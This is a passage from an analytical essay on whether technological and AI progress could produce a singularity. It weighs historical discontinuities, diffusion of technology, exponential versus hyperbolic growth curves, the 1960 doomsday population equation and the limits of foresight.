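The research group AI Impacts (2015) looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology to learn how likely AI was to make one. For each measure of progress, such as the length of the longest bridge span, the researchers extended the past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, then calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new record represented. They counted anything over ten years as a discontinuity and anything over a hundred as a large one. They called a discontinuity "robust" if they judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

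*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends and reports that ten events caused large, robust jumps in them. Eight are in the table. The other two are the Pyramid of Djoser, which was far taller than earlier structures, and the George Washington Bridge.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
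| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second working cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The steamship Great Eastern | Size of ship | about 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
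| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump, and on average the jumps made up about 14% of a trend's total progress. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, since the researchers chose trends that they thought might contain jumps. Grace still came to think that large jumps were more common than she had believed. Progress at the technological frontier is therefore not always gradual.

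But a technical record can jump without much change in people's lives. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so anything longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed after about a month, and people waited eight years for another. Progress was also smoother on the measures closest to what people want from a product. AI Impacts found large jumps in 11 of 16 "product features", such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six measures of a product's overall performance. Six is a small sample, but the pattern is what a gradualist would expect.

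Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of an abrupt change in what was physically possible that took several years to become a change in cost. The best earlier explosives released about twice as much energy per kilogram as TNT, and the first nuclear weapons released about 4,500 times as much. Yet AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds no clear improvement in cost. In 2014 dollars, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if development costs are shared among the nine bombs built by 1946, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares them with firebombing instead and concludes that nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper by 1950.

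Some jumps were also foreseeable, and an abrupt change can be easier to foresee than a smooth one. Aeroplanes got steadily faster for years, but they couldn't compete with ships across the Atlantic because they couldn't fly that far. When their range reached the width of the ocean in 1919, the record speed for a crossing jumped, reflecting years of gradual improvement at once. Ballistic missiles caused another jump in 1957, because a missile has to travel at enormous speed to reach another continent. Grace points out that someone following the progress of rockets could plausibly have predicted that jump.

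The Great Eastern is an odder case. Grace notes that the size of British warships, her proxy for ships in general, had been growing roughly hyperbolically, towards a finite-time singularity in the late 1860s. The Great Eastern was enormous, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of that trend, and on the same trend ships would soon have become arbitrarily large. Instead, it seems to have taken about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship. The Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds, and ran at a loss until its owners sold it for laying cables.

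Grace also found that jumps tend to accompany lasting changes in the speed of progress. Fifteen of the trends changed speed fairly sharply, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace made this observation quickly and thinks it needs checking. If it holds up, a jump's main effect may be the faster progress that follows, which diffusion would smooth but not prevent.

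### A surge instead of a singularity

The philosopher Max More, one of thirteen commentators on Vinge's idea in 1998, used diffusion to argue against a singularity: "Even if superintelligence appears discontinuously, the effects on the world will be continuous." He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because a superintelligence would need money and people's cooperation, would have to wait for the results of experiments, and would mostly have to work at the pace of the slower organisations around it. His example was the business computer, which companies had used for decades before they reorganised their work enough to become noticeably more productive.

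More said the speed of the surge would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. He also allowed that physical changes might come quickly if advanced robots and nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) already existed. His argument is stronger for a single brilliant machine that depends on human institutions to get anything done than for millions of copies that can trade with one another and run their own factories.

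In the same discussion, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford said that most of humanity would not take part in a singularity and would barely notice if a small group moved out of view. He thought the group would still depend on everyone else for physical power. Vinge disagreed only with this last part, since he thought it plausible that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure. If he is right, the friction that More relied on would slow the effects on ordinary people but not progress at the frontier.

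In his comment on Vinge, Sandberg argued that if technology builds on itself and advances faster than knowledge spreads, the differences between groups will grow. People with a useful new technology are more likely to get the next one early, so an initial lead can grow. He countered that trade, scientific publication and learning from others tend to reduce these differences. He also doubted that a small group could get far ahead in everything, because advanced projects need specialists in so many fields.

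Whether the gap between the best technology and what most people have grows depends on how it is measured. Suppose the power of the best technology doubles every year and most people are always five years behind. The best technology is then always 2^5 = 32 times as powerful as what they have, but the absolute difference doubles every year. If the doubling time falls to six months and the lag stays at five years, the ratio rises to 2^10 = 1,024. The lag would have to fall to two and a half years to keep the ratio at 32.

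Sandberg thought lags were shrinking. In the 1980s, Swedes called the mobile phone a "yuppie-nalle", or yuppie's teddy bear, because almost only the rich had one. By 1998, mobile phones were ordinary. But he warned that how fast a technology spreads has to be compared with how fast new ones emerge, and he didn't claim to know which would be faster.

Vinge replied that installation would no longer be much of an obstacle. In the past, rich countries were sometimes slow to adopt a new system because they had spent so much on the old one. Over the next thirty years, he expected an era of "instant" or "throw-away" infrastructure. The new technologies would be so superior and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them, whatever they had already spent. He imagined that the world's poor regions might give way to a patchwork of advanced and backward areas, perhaps differing from one city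 block to the next.

Nearly all of those thirty years have passed, and Vinge looks right about software but much less right about the equipment it runs on. A new program can reach a phone in minutes, but a power station or a chip factory still takes years to build. Even where Vinge is right, his reply helps the gradualist only with the gap between the frontier and ordinary life, and it does so by making each innovation spread more abruptly.

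### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the theory of diffusion to AI. They distinguish four stages: the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, the early adoption of those products, and society's slower adaptation to them. Language models are an invention, for example, and an AI code editor is a product. Individuals who use the editor to write simple apps for themselves are early adopters. If everyone eventually has software made to order, that will be adaptation. Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limit, and that AI will therefore transform society over decades.

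Their historical comparison is the electrification of factories. Owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around electric power, which took decades. Silverberg mentions that the economist Paul David used the same comparison in 1991 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity, and thinks the faster growth of the 1990s may have supported David's explanation.

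Surveys so far suggest that people have taken up AI unusually quickly and companies more slowly. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that more than half of working-age American adults were using generative AI by August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. At a similar stage, about a fifth had used a personal computer and about 30% the internet. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. If that rise were part of a logistic curve, adoption by companies would take about nine years to go from 10% to 90%, close to the ten-year example above. But two points are far too few to establish a curve, and a company counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its work around AI or only tried it in one department.

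That difference explains some of the disagreement about how fast AI is spreading, since its spread looks very fast when measured by users and much slower when measured by redesigned organisations. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will diffuse slowly and that there are strict speed limits to its progress. It particularly disputes the idea that safety concerns could hold back adoption for decades. Caution does restrain institutions more than individuals. A hospital may spend years approving a diagnostic system, while one of its doctors can consult a chatbot immediately. oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) grants that AI will spread slowly where safety is critical, but denies that this makes it a normal technology.

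The gradualist argument also needs slow diffusion to let people see what is coming, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not believe that it does. Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, calls unpredictable social effects a hallmark of powerful technologies such as the car and social media. These effects come from complicated interactions between people and a technology, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. The essay notes that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not materialised. Two leading defenders of gradual change therefore accept something close to the gradualist's second step but reject an easy route to the third.

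### Effects that do not wait for adoption

A diffusion curve describes how many people have a technology. For many technologies this is a good guide to the effects, since a telephone is of little use until other people have one. But some technologies affect people who never adopt them. By 1946 the United States had built nine nuclear weapons, and these were enough to change the world's military situation. The public also had no chance to watch early users. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first explosion. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* calculates that even if explosives had improved gradually over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years' worth of progress at the old rate.

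A mathematical proof needs even less adoption. When the mathematician in the opening example reads that someone has proved the Riemann hypothesis, its status has changed for everyone, including people who will never read the proof. New uses of the result may take years to spread, but news that a machine helped find it spreads the same day.

Software also breaks the link between diffusion and gradual change, because a product that spread gradually can later change for all its users at once. The logistic curve assumes that each person adopts an innovation separately, and in the ten-year example, no more than 11% of people did so in any year. But if half of a population already uses a chatbot, the company that runs it can give them all a new model overnight. They may still take months to discover what the new model can do, so their habits will change more slowly than their software. This limits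 how quickly they benefit from the model, but gives them no warning before it arrives.

The hardest case for the gradualist is an AI system that stays inside the laboratory. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's account with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. For Narayanan and Kapoor, progress depends on feedback from real-world use, so a laboratory cannot get far ahead of its customers. In the scenario, AI systems do the research that improves their successors, so the only use that matters for progress is the laboratory's own.

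Which account is right depends on how much of the necessary feedback a laboratory can produce for itself. A system can test a computer program or check a formal proof in the laboratory, but it can't learn there how a new drug affects patients over ten years or how a city reacts to a new kind of transport. So a laboratory might get far ahead of everyone else in programming and mathematics while staying close to them in medicine. If skill at programming is enough to build much better AI, that would be a large exception to gradual change, because a company could go through several generations of systems in a year before the public used any of them. Adoption might rise smoothly once the company released a system, but it would begin only after those generations had been built.

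## Whether the steep part of the curve is always now

If a laboratory builds several generations of AI systems in a year, a graph of its progress will look almost vertical at the right-hand edge. Kevin Kelly argues on The Technium that people are wrong to see a singularity in such a graph, because the point where exponential growth seems to shoot up to infinity is always "just about now". People in earlier centuries would have seen the same thing, and he expects a graph drawn in 3006 to make a singularity look near too.

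Kelly is right about exponential curves. But a hyperbolic curve has a date that does not move away as people approach it.

### Why no date on an exponential curve is special

Suppose a quantity doubles every two years, and an analyst graphs the last 40 years with today's value at the top. Two years ago, the curve was at half that height. Ten years ago it was at 1/32, or about 3%, so the first 30 years look flat and nearly the whole rise appears in the last ten.

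Ten years later she draws the graph again. The quantity is 32 times as large, but the graph has exactly the same shape, and only the numbers on the vertical axis are different. The point that used to be at the top is now at 3% of the height, in the flat part.

Philip Winston made a series of pictures of this effect, which Kelly added to his essay. In the first, the curve looks vertical 30 years from the start. When Winston extends it by ten years, that point looks flat and the curve looks vertical at its new end. The last picture uses a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, and the curve becomes a straight line with no steep part.

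The proof is short. Let f(t) = A × 2^(t/d), where A is the value at time zero and d is the doubling time. Then s years later,

f(t + s) = A × 2^((t + s)/d) = 2^(s/d) × f(t).

When a quantity grows exponentially, waiting a fixed number of years multiplies every value on the curve by the same constant, which is 32 if the quantity doubles every two years and the wait is ten. Relabelling the vertical axis cancels this constant, so nobody can tell from the shape of the curve which date is today. An exponential curve also seems to have a "knee", where it turns sharply upwards. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis explains in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that anyone can move the knee into the future by choosing a larger vertical scale.

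Altman describes the same picture in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that the curve of technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it is one smooth curve. Kelly infers that the singularity is meaningless, while Altman infers that it happens a bit at a time. If progress really is a smooth exponential, no point on the curve marks the start of the singularity. That may be why Altman's descriptions are hard to reconcile. By December 2026, months after he had announced the singularity's arrival, he was saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

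### Thresholds that come from outside the curve

Kurzweil answered Kelly within a few months in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006). He agrees that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but he objects that identical doublings can have very different consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 20 million, which looked the same on the curve but changed far more people's lives.

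In an extension of Kurzweil's example, a network that starts with 10,000 computers and doubles every year will have 8 billion, about one for each person alive, after 19.6 years. Ten years in, that threshold is only 9.6 years away, even though the curve looks as steep as it did at the start.

Exponential growth can pass a threshold on a definite date, as long as something other than the curve's shape defines the threshold. Vinge's threshold is defined by superhuman intelligence, so it meets this condition. Kelly's proof only works against someone who infers a singularity from the steepness of the graph.

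### The chart with today at its edge

Much of Kelly's case rests on a chart by Kurzweil called "Countdown to Singularity", which shows the time between major events shrinking over the history of life and technology. The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month, found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart, and asked where they all were.

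Kelly concludes that the chart would have looked much the same at almost any time. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, it would have suggested that the singularity was happening then. (Franklin died in 1790, but the argument doesn't depend on him.)

However, this chart does not show exponential growth. Both of its axes are logarithmic, and the horizontal one measures how long ago each event happened. In Drum's figures, the gap between major inventions is roughly a quarter of the time since they happened. By that rule, the gap is 2,500 years for inventions made 10,000 years ago, 25 years for those made a century ago, and about a week for those made last month. Exponential growth makes a straight line only if the time axis is linear, but Kelly treats a straight line on this kind of chart as exponential. Bellina and colleagues plot a similar list of milestones on two logarithmic axes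 and identify the straight line as hyperbolic growth.

If the gaps between major inventions really were a quarter of the time remaining until 2005, inventions around 1780 would have been about 56 years apart. They would have had to be only five years apart for Franklin's line to plunge towards 1800 in the same way. His line would therefore have stopped falling at a gap of about 50 years, and he would have had no reason to announce a singularity.

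Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", partly because a logarithmic time axis can never reach the present. Equal steps along it stand for ten years ago, one year ago, a tenth of a year ago and so on without end. He is right that the line can't be trusted near its end. If the gaps were shrinking towards 2045 instead of 2005, inventions made 10,000 years before 2005 would be 2,510 years apart instead of 2,500, a difference no historian could detect. A century before 2005, the gap would be 35 years instead of 25. In 2005 it would be ten years, which would explain why the inventions Drum expected had not appeared. Almost all the evidence about which date the gaps are shrinking towards is in the most recent part of the record, where people disagree most about which events were important.

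Kelly may still be right about lists of milestones, but for a different reason, which is human memory. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber lists turning points whose spacing keeps halving as they approach about 2040. He warns readers not to take the list too seriously, since he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see 2040. He imagines a historian in 1525 who considers European printing (about 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later, and the Reformation another 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, this historian would expect history to converge in 1540.

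Schmidhuber wonders whether societies give equal space in memory to stretches of the past that get longer the further back they lie, so that the last 50 to 100 years get as much space as the 100 years before them. Anyone who listed events from such memories would find the gaps between them shrinking towards their own time. The singularity would then always seem near, even if inventions had arrived at a constant rate.

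Modis tried to reduce such bias by combining lists from several people. For *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates and added 25 milestones from ChatGPT. In 2012 he had pointed out that if the exponential pattern held, 2025 alone would bring more milestones than the whole twentieth century. His newer list has only one milestone after the internet, AI, which he dates to 2023. He expects the next of similar importance in about 2050. But he counts all of AI as one milestone. Someone who counted ChatGPT, the first AI proof of a famous conjecture and the first driverless taxis separately would find milestones getting closer together again.

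### A date that stays where it is

Population and output are easier to count than milestones. For them, the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth is a matter of arithmetic. The simplest hyperbola is

N(t) = C / (T − t),

where C is a constant and T is the date of the singularity. The doubling time is always half the time remaining, so it is 20 years when 40 years remain and six months when one year remains.

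Shifting this curve in time does more than rescale it. After s years, the curve is s years closer to becoming infinite, and rescaling the vertical axis doesn't change that. The table compares an exponential with a hyperbola that becomes infinite at T = 40 years. Both start at 1 and reach 2 after 20 years.

| Year | Exponential | Its doubling time | Hyperbola | Its doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
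| 0 | 1 | 20 years | 1 | 20 years |
| 20 | 2 | 20 years | 2 | 10 years |
| 30 | 2.8 | 20 years | 4 | 5 years |
| 35 | 3.4 | 20 years | 8 | 2.5 years |
| 39 | 3.9 | 20 years | 40 | 6 months |
| 40 | 4 | 20 years | infinite | none |

During the first 20 years, the two curves never differ by more than about 6%. With ordinary measurement errors, someone who had seen only one doubling could not tell which curve they were on, but by year 35 the difference would be obvious.

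The current growth rate also gives a quick estimate of T. On this hyperbola, the growth rate at time t is 1/(T − t), so the time remaining is 1 divided by the growth rate. By this estimate, a quantity growing at 2% a year will reach infinity in 50 years.

If growth is exponential, the rate is still 2% next year and the estimated singularity is still 50 years away. The estimated date moves later by exactly one year every year, which is the purest form of Kelly's mirage. If growth is hyperbolic, the rate rises and the time remaining shrinks by one year every year, so the estimated date stays the same. If the growth rate is falling, the date moves later by more than one year every year.

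### The doomsday equation

The most famous date of this kind comes from *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. *Doomsday* suggested that people are different because they can communicate. A larger population can form more effective coalitions against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size.

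They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99,

where τ is the number of years left before 2026.87. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost the simple hyperbola. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, which is remarkably little for two thousand years of rough population figures.

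The decimal 0.87 corresponds to mid-November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of the 13th was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster's paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years on either side.

The table compares the curve with United Nations population estimates and gives the growth rate that the formula implies for each year.

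| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion | 53% |

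For over thirty years the real population was slightly larger than the formula predicted. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to falter around 1993, and Shendruk (2026) also puts this in the 1990s in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. Yet Sandberg writes that the population had stopped fitting the hyperbola by 1970.

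These dates differ because growth slowed long before the total fell behind. The world's population growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, when the curve implied about 1.6%, and has since dropped below 1%. The population had built up enough of a lead to stay above the curve for another two decades. In 1990, the doomsday equation would still have seemed to fit well to anyone who looked only at the total, although the growth rate had stopped rising about twenty years earlier.

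Cohen's explanation is that people chose to have fewer children, which von Foerster hadn't allowed for. The formula did leave this out, but the criticism is slightly unfair to the paper. Von Foerster and colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat", a way of controlling population, and calculated that the average family would have to shrink to just above two children. The average is now close to that, mostly without population control.

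Even if people had wanted large families, population could not have followed the hyperbola all the way to the singularity, because from the middle of 2025 it would have had to double in less time than a pregnancy takes. Sandberg describes a modified model by the physicist Sergei Kapitza that removes the singularity by including the limits of human reproduction. In that model, growth slows after about 2000.

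### How fitted dates move

The quick estimate gives a later date for infinite population as growth slows. In the late 1960s, when growth was about 2% a year, the estimated date was 50 years ahead, in the late 2010s. In 1990, with growth of about 1.8%, it was 56 years ahead, in the 2040s. Growth is now about 0.85%, which puts the date almost 120 years ahead, in the 2140s. For world population, the singularity has moved away even faster than Kelly's argument implies.

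But it did not always retreat. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that if earlier rulers had known the equation and the population figures of their day, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These are margins of error around the same date in the 2020s. Charlemagne's margin was about a quarter of the time remaining, and Napoleon's was about an eighth.

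In Bellina and colleagues' retelling, Charlemagne would have projected the singularity 300 years into the future and Napoleon 30 years. This would put the dates at about 1100 and in the 1830s, and make the doomsday equation look as if it had produced a long series of false alarms. The 1960 paper makes nearly the opposite point, that people a thousand years apart would have found roughly the same date. It doesn't include the calculations, so the exact margins deserve some caution.

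Even the retold version would not support Kelly. If the gap had shrunk from 300 years to 30 over a thousand years, people would have been getting closer to the date, which they can't do if the gap is constant. A shrinking gap doesn't guarantee that they reach the date, because it could fall to a tenth of its size every thousand years and never reach zero. They reach it only if the gap closes in a finite time, as it does on a hyperbola.

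Other fitted dates have moved because the data or the method changed. Earlier researchers fitted hyperbolas to two lists of milestones and got 2027 and 2029. Bellina and colleagues refitted one of these lists and got about 2058. A similar fit to economic output per person put the singularity in 2005. Bellina and colleagues conclude that a reliable date is almost impossible to estimate. That seems right for milestones, where moving the date by decades hardly changes the fit to most of the points. It is too pessimistic for a long, well-measured series, since the population figures for 1960 to 2000 were enough to show that growth no longer followed the hyperbola.

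### Which curve fits the present

The line between exponential growth and a singularity is very thin. Sandberg discusses a model in which knowledge, X, helps to produce more knowledge:

dX/dt = g × X^φ.

If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential at the rate g. If φ is even slightly above 1, X becomes infinite after 1/(g × (φ − 1)) years, starting from X = 1. With g at 2% a year, that takes 50 years if φ is 2, 500 years if φ is 1.1, and 5,000 years if φ is 1.01. The population curve corresponds to a φ of about 2. With a φ of 1.01, people could collect data for centuries without noticing that growth was not exponential.

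Sandberg complains that economists often choose equations that rule out explosive growth because they regard infinite knowledge as impossible. But a model with a singularity can fit the data for a long time before it fails, as the population curve did for about two thousand years.

World output over the very long run has also sped up, but not necessarily along a hyperbola. Hanson found that a few exponential periods, each much faster than the one before, fit the last two million years better. In Sandberg's report of this model, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years in the farming era, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. The last figure should not be taken literally, because world output now takes about two decades to double. Over a long enough span, such a series of periods looks like a hyperbola. Kelly is right that no date within a period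 is special, but the transitions between periods are, and nobody can predict the next one from the current curve.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first published in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a new acceleration in growth. He reasoned that if computers were about to take over most production, productivity should already be growing faster and capital should be earning a larger share of income. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate the current wave of AI, so they are useful as a baseline but are weak evidence about the present.

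Slower growth today also doesn't prove that a ceiling is close. Modis argues that every natural exponential eventually turns into an S-curve, and his examples include American oil production, where the two curves fitted equally well until 1951. But people can misjudge the top of an S-curve as easily as the date of a singularity. In 2012 Modis wrote that internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population, and it is now above 90%.

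For AI, the shape of the curve depends partly on the unit of measurement. A post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows that the ratings of chess computers rose in a nearly straight line for over 30 years, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. Each additional 400 rating points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds. But if AI progress were hyperbolic, changing from odds to rating points would not remove the singularity at T, because the logarithm of a hyperbola is also infinite there.

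The research organisation METR uses a unit that is easier to interpret, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, METR found that this time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In 2024 and early 2025 it doubled about every four months. Hyperbolic growth would shorten the doubling time, but so would a single switch from one exponential to a faster one.

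This test has already ruled out the simple hyperbola. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took half as long as the one before, the task length would have become infinite after eight months, before the end of 2025. A gentler acceleration is much harder to rule out. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the task length would become infinite after 40 months, in the middle of 2028. The first five doublings would take about 16 months, compared with 20 on an ordinary exponential, and errors in measuring the task lengths could easily hide the difference.

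## Whether people can always see a short way ahead

The third step of the gradualist argument holds that people can always foresee the main possibilities a short time ahead. We can't tell from a growth curve whether this is true, because the curve doesn't show how much of the growth people foresaw.

### Possibility, timing and consequences

People can foresee that an invention is possible, when it will come, or what it will lead to, and they often get one of these right and the others wrong. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quotes I. J. Good's 1965 judgement that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Good saw the possibility long before most people, but his date was wrong. He thought this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.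 Vinge thought Good had left out the disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge's own forecast was just as uneven. He was fairly confident that superhuman intelligence was possible, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the idea of the singularity to become commonplace as the event approached, but thought the event might still be "a great surprise and a greater unknown". He could therefore accept step 3 if it meant only that people will know beforehand that superhuman machines are possible, but not if it meant that they will also foresee the consequences.

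In 1998 Vinge also suggested a sign that the singularity was coming. If engineers building the most powerful systems switched from deterministic methods to biological ones, he thought it probably was, and in ten or fifteen years such systems might be best described as animals. Neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing line by line, fit this fairly well. But people can't tell from such a sign whether the singularity is two years away or thirty.

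By October 2026, the mathematician who followed the news could imagine a machine helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but she didn't know that it would happen in November. She still doesn't know what mathematicians will do for a living in ten years.

### The debate of 1998

Vinge was used to people doubting that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. But the commentators Hanson recruited in 1998 more often attacked Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

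Hanson saw "no sharp horizon" ahead. He thought people's view of the future "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans can think and talk about almost anything, so he thought someone could probably explain a better mind to them. He added that groups of people already manage systems too complex for any one person to understand.

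Hal Finney pointed out on the email list that even insects predict humans in a way. A butterfly avoids humans as it avoids any large animal, and since some humans try to catch butterflies, this crude model serves it well. Humans might likewise predict the few things about posthumans that matter most to humans and miss nearly everything else.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it a very strong claim that the world after a singularity is unpredictable, because it means that people know little about that world and cannot find out more. He thought people could already predict some of it. A superintelligence would probably colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and if several independent agents competed, people could use economic reasoning to predict part of their behaviour. The values that people gave the first superintelligence would also narrow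 down what it did. But Bostrom allowed that someone might know that posthumans would maximise pleasure without being able to work out which arrangement of matter would achieve this. His point about values also rests on the large assumption that the machine's creators make no serious mistake.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that predictions can be useful without being certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, people could sensibly give Bill Clinton a high probability of beating Bob Dole without being sure he would. Ruling things out also helps. Special relativity makes it very unlikely that any machine will ever send a signal faster than light. In 1982, physicists noticed that quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state, although the facts needed to prove this had been known since the 1920s. Nielsen admitted that such limits were arguably not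 so interesting, and he wasn't sure that people could say much about future politics or economics.

In step 4 of the gradualist argument, a singularity is a boundary past which nobody can foresee *anything*. By that definition, Nielsen's examples are almost enough to show that nobody will ever reach one. But they would show this equally well if all the change came in a single afternoon, so the conclusion wouldn't depend on change being gradual. Whether change is gradual matters only if the argument is about the things people most want to foresee, and Nielsen was unsure about those.

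Vinge conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that even superhumans could not attain, and said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still supported the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find "a more level-headed view" more plausible. On that view, for example, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, but have extraordinarily good intuition because of everything going on beneath it.

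On 7 September, Hanson wrote to the email list that he was now mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He now saw timing as the central issue. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that if humanity's descendants survived another billion years, they might well create superhuman machines and a world that is very hard to imagine today. Vinge expected the machines within a few decades, and the transformed world within a few years after that.

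### Fixed and moving observers

Some of the commentators saw that the answer depends on the observer. Alexander Chislenko preferred "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because it implied an observer, many possible points of entry and "an ever-elusive position". This is close to the gradualist's conclusion. Yet Chislenko also thought the singularity had already arrived for most people, because they had no useful model of where civilisation was heading, and a faster future would confuse them about as much as the present did.

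Damien Sullivan wrote that progress is bewildering to anyone who imagines watching it without changing along with it. His extreme example is a chimpanzee watching early humans take over, and a closer one is isolated hunter-gatherers meeting an industrial society. But he found it implausible that the people causing the change, and the enthusiasts following their work, would be unable to keep up with it as it happened. He did allow for a "practical singularity", in which beings who think a thousand times faster than humans swamp everyone else.

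Sullivan's person who stands still is a fixed observer, and his enthusiast is a moving one. If h(t) is the foresight horizon at date t, a fixed observer whose knowledge stops at date s can see only as far as s + h(s), however much time passes. A moving observer at date t can see as far as t + h(t), which is later than t if they have any foresight.

The question is too easy to answer with either kind of observer. Moving observers with some foresight can never pass their own horizon, because it is always ahead of them, so by that standard nobody could ever cross a singularity. Fixed observers always end up past theirs unless their foresight is unlimited, so by that standard people cross a singularity in every century, although it takes longer when change is slow. A date T counts as a singularity only if nobody who lives before it can see past it.

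*The event horizon is near*, a short blog post, draws a similar distinction for black holes. An event horizon looks like a singularity to a fixed observer outside, but to someone falling in, it always appears to be further down. This seems to support the gradualist, but according to *A Place at the End of Time*, a falling object crosses the horizon in a finite time by its own clock, even though outside observers see it freeze there. So travellers can cross a boundary on a definite date even if it always seems to be ahead of them.

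### A horizon that retreats too slowly

Having some foresight at every date does not rule out a singularity. In the earlier example, foresight always covers half the time left before T, so people can see five years ahead when T is ten years away, and twelve hours ahead when it is one day away.

In symbols, h(t) = (T − t)/2, so the furthest date people can see is

t + h(t) = (T + t)/2.

The furthest date people can foresee moves forward by only six months each year, so they catch up with it at T. If they could always see exactly one year ahead, that date would move forward by a full year every year, and they would never catch up.

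Someone could look ahead, wait until the furthest date she could see, and then look again. If she starts ten years before T, her first look covers 5 years, her second 2.5 years, her third 1.25 years, and so on. However many times she looks, the total stays below ten years. But if each look covered at least six months, she would see past T by the twenty-first look at the latest.

The gradualist only has to show that foresight does not shrink to zero by any definite date, which is slightly weaker than showing that it always stays above a fixed minimum. If foresight halved every ten years forever, it would eventually fall below any minimum but never reach zero. People living shortly before any proposed date for a singularity would therefore still be able to see past it.

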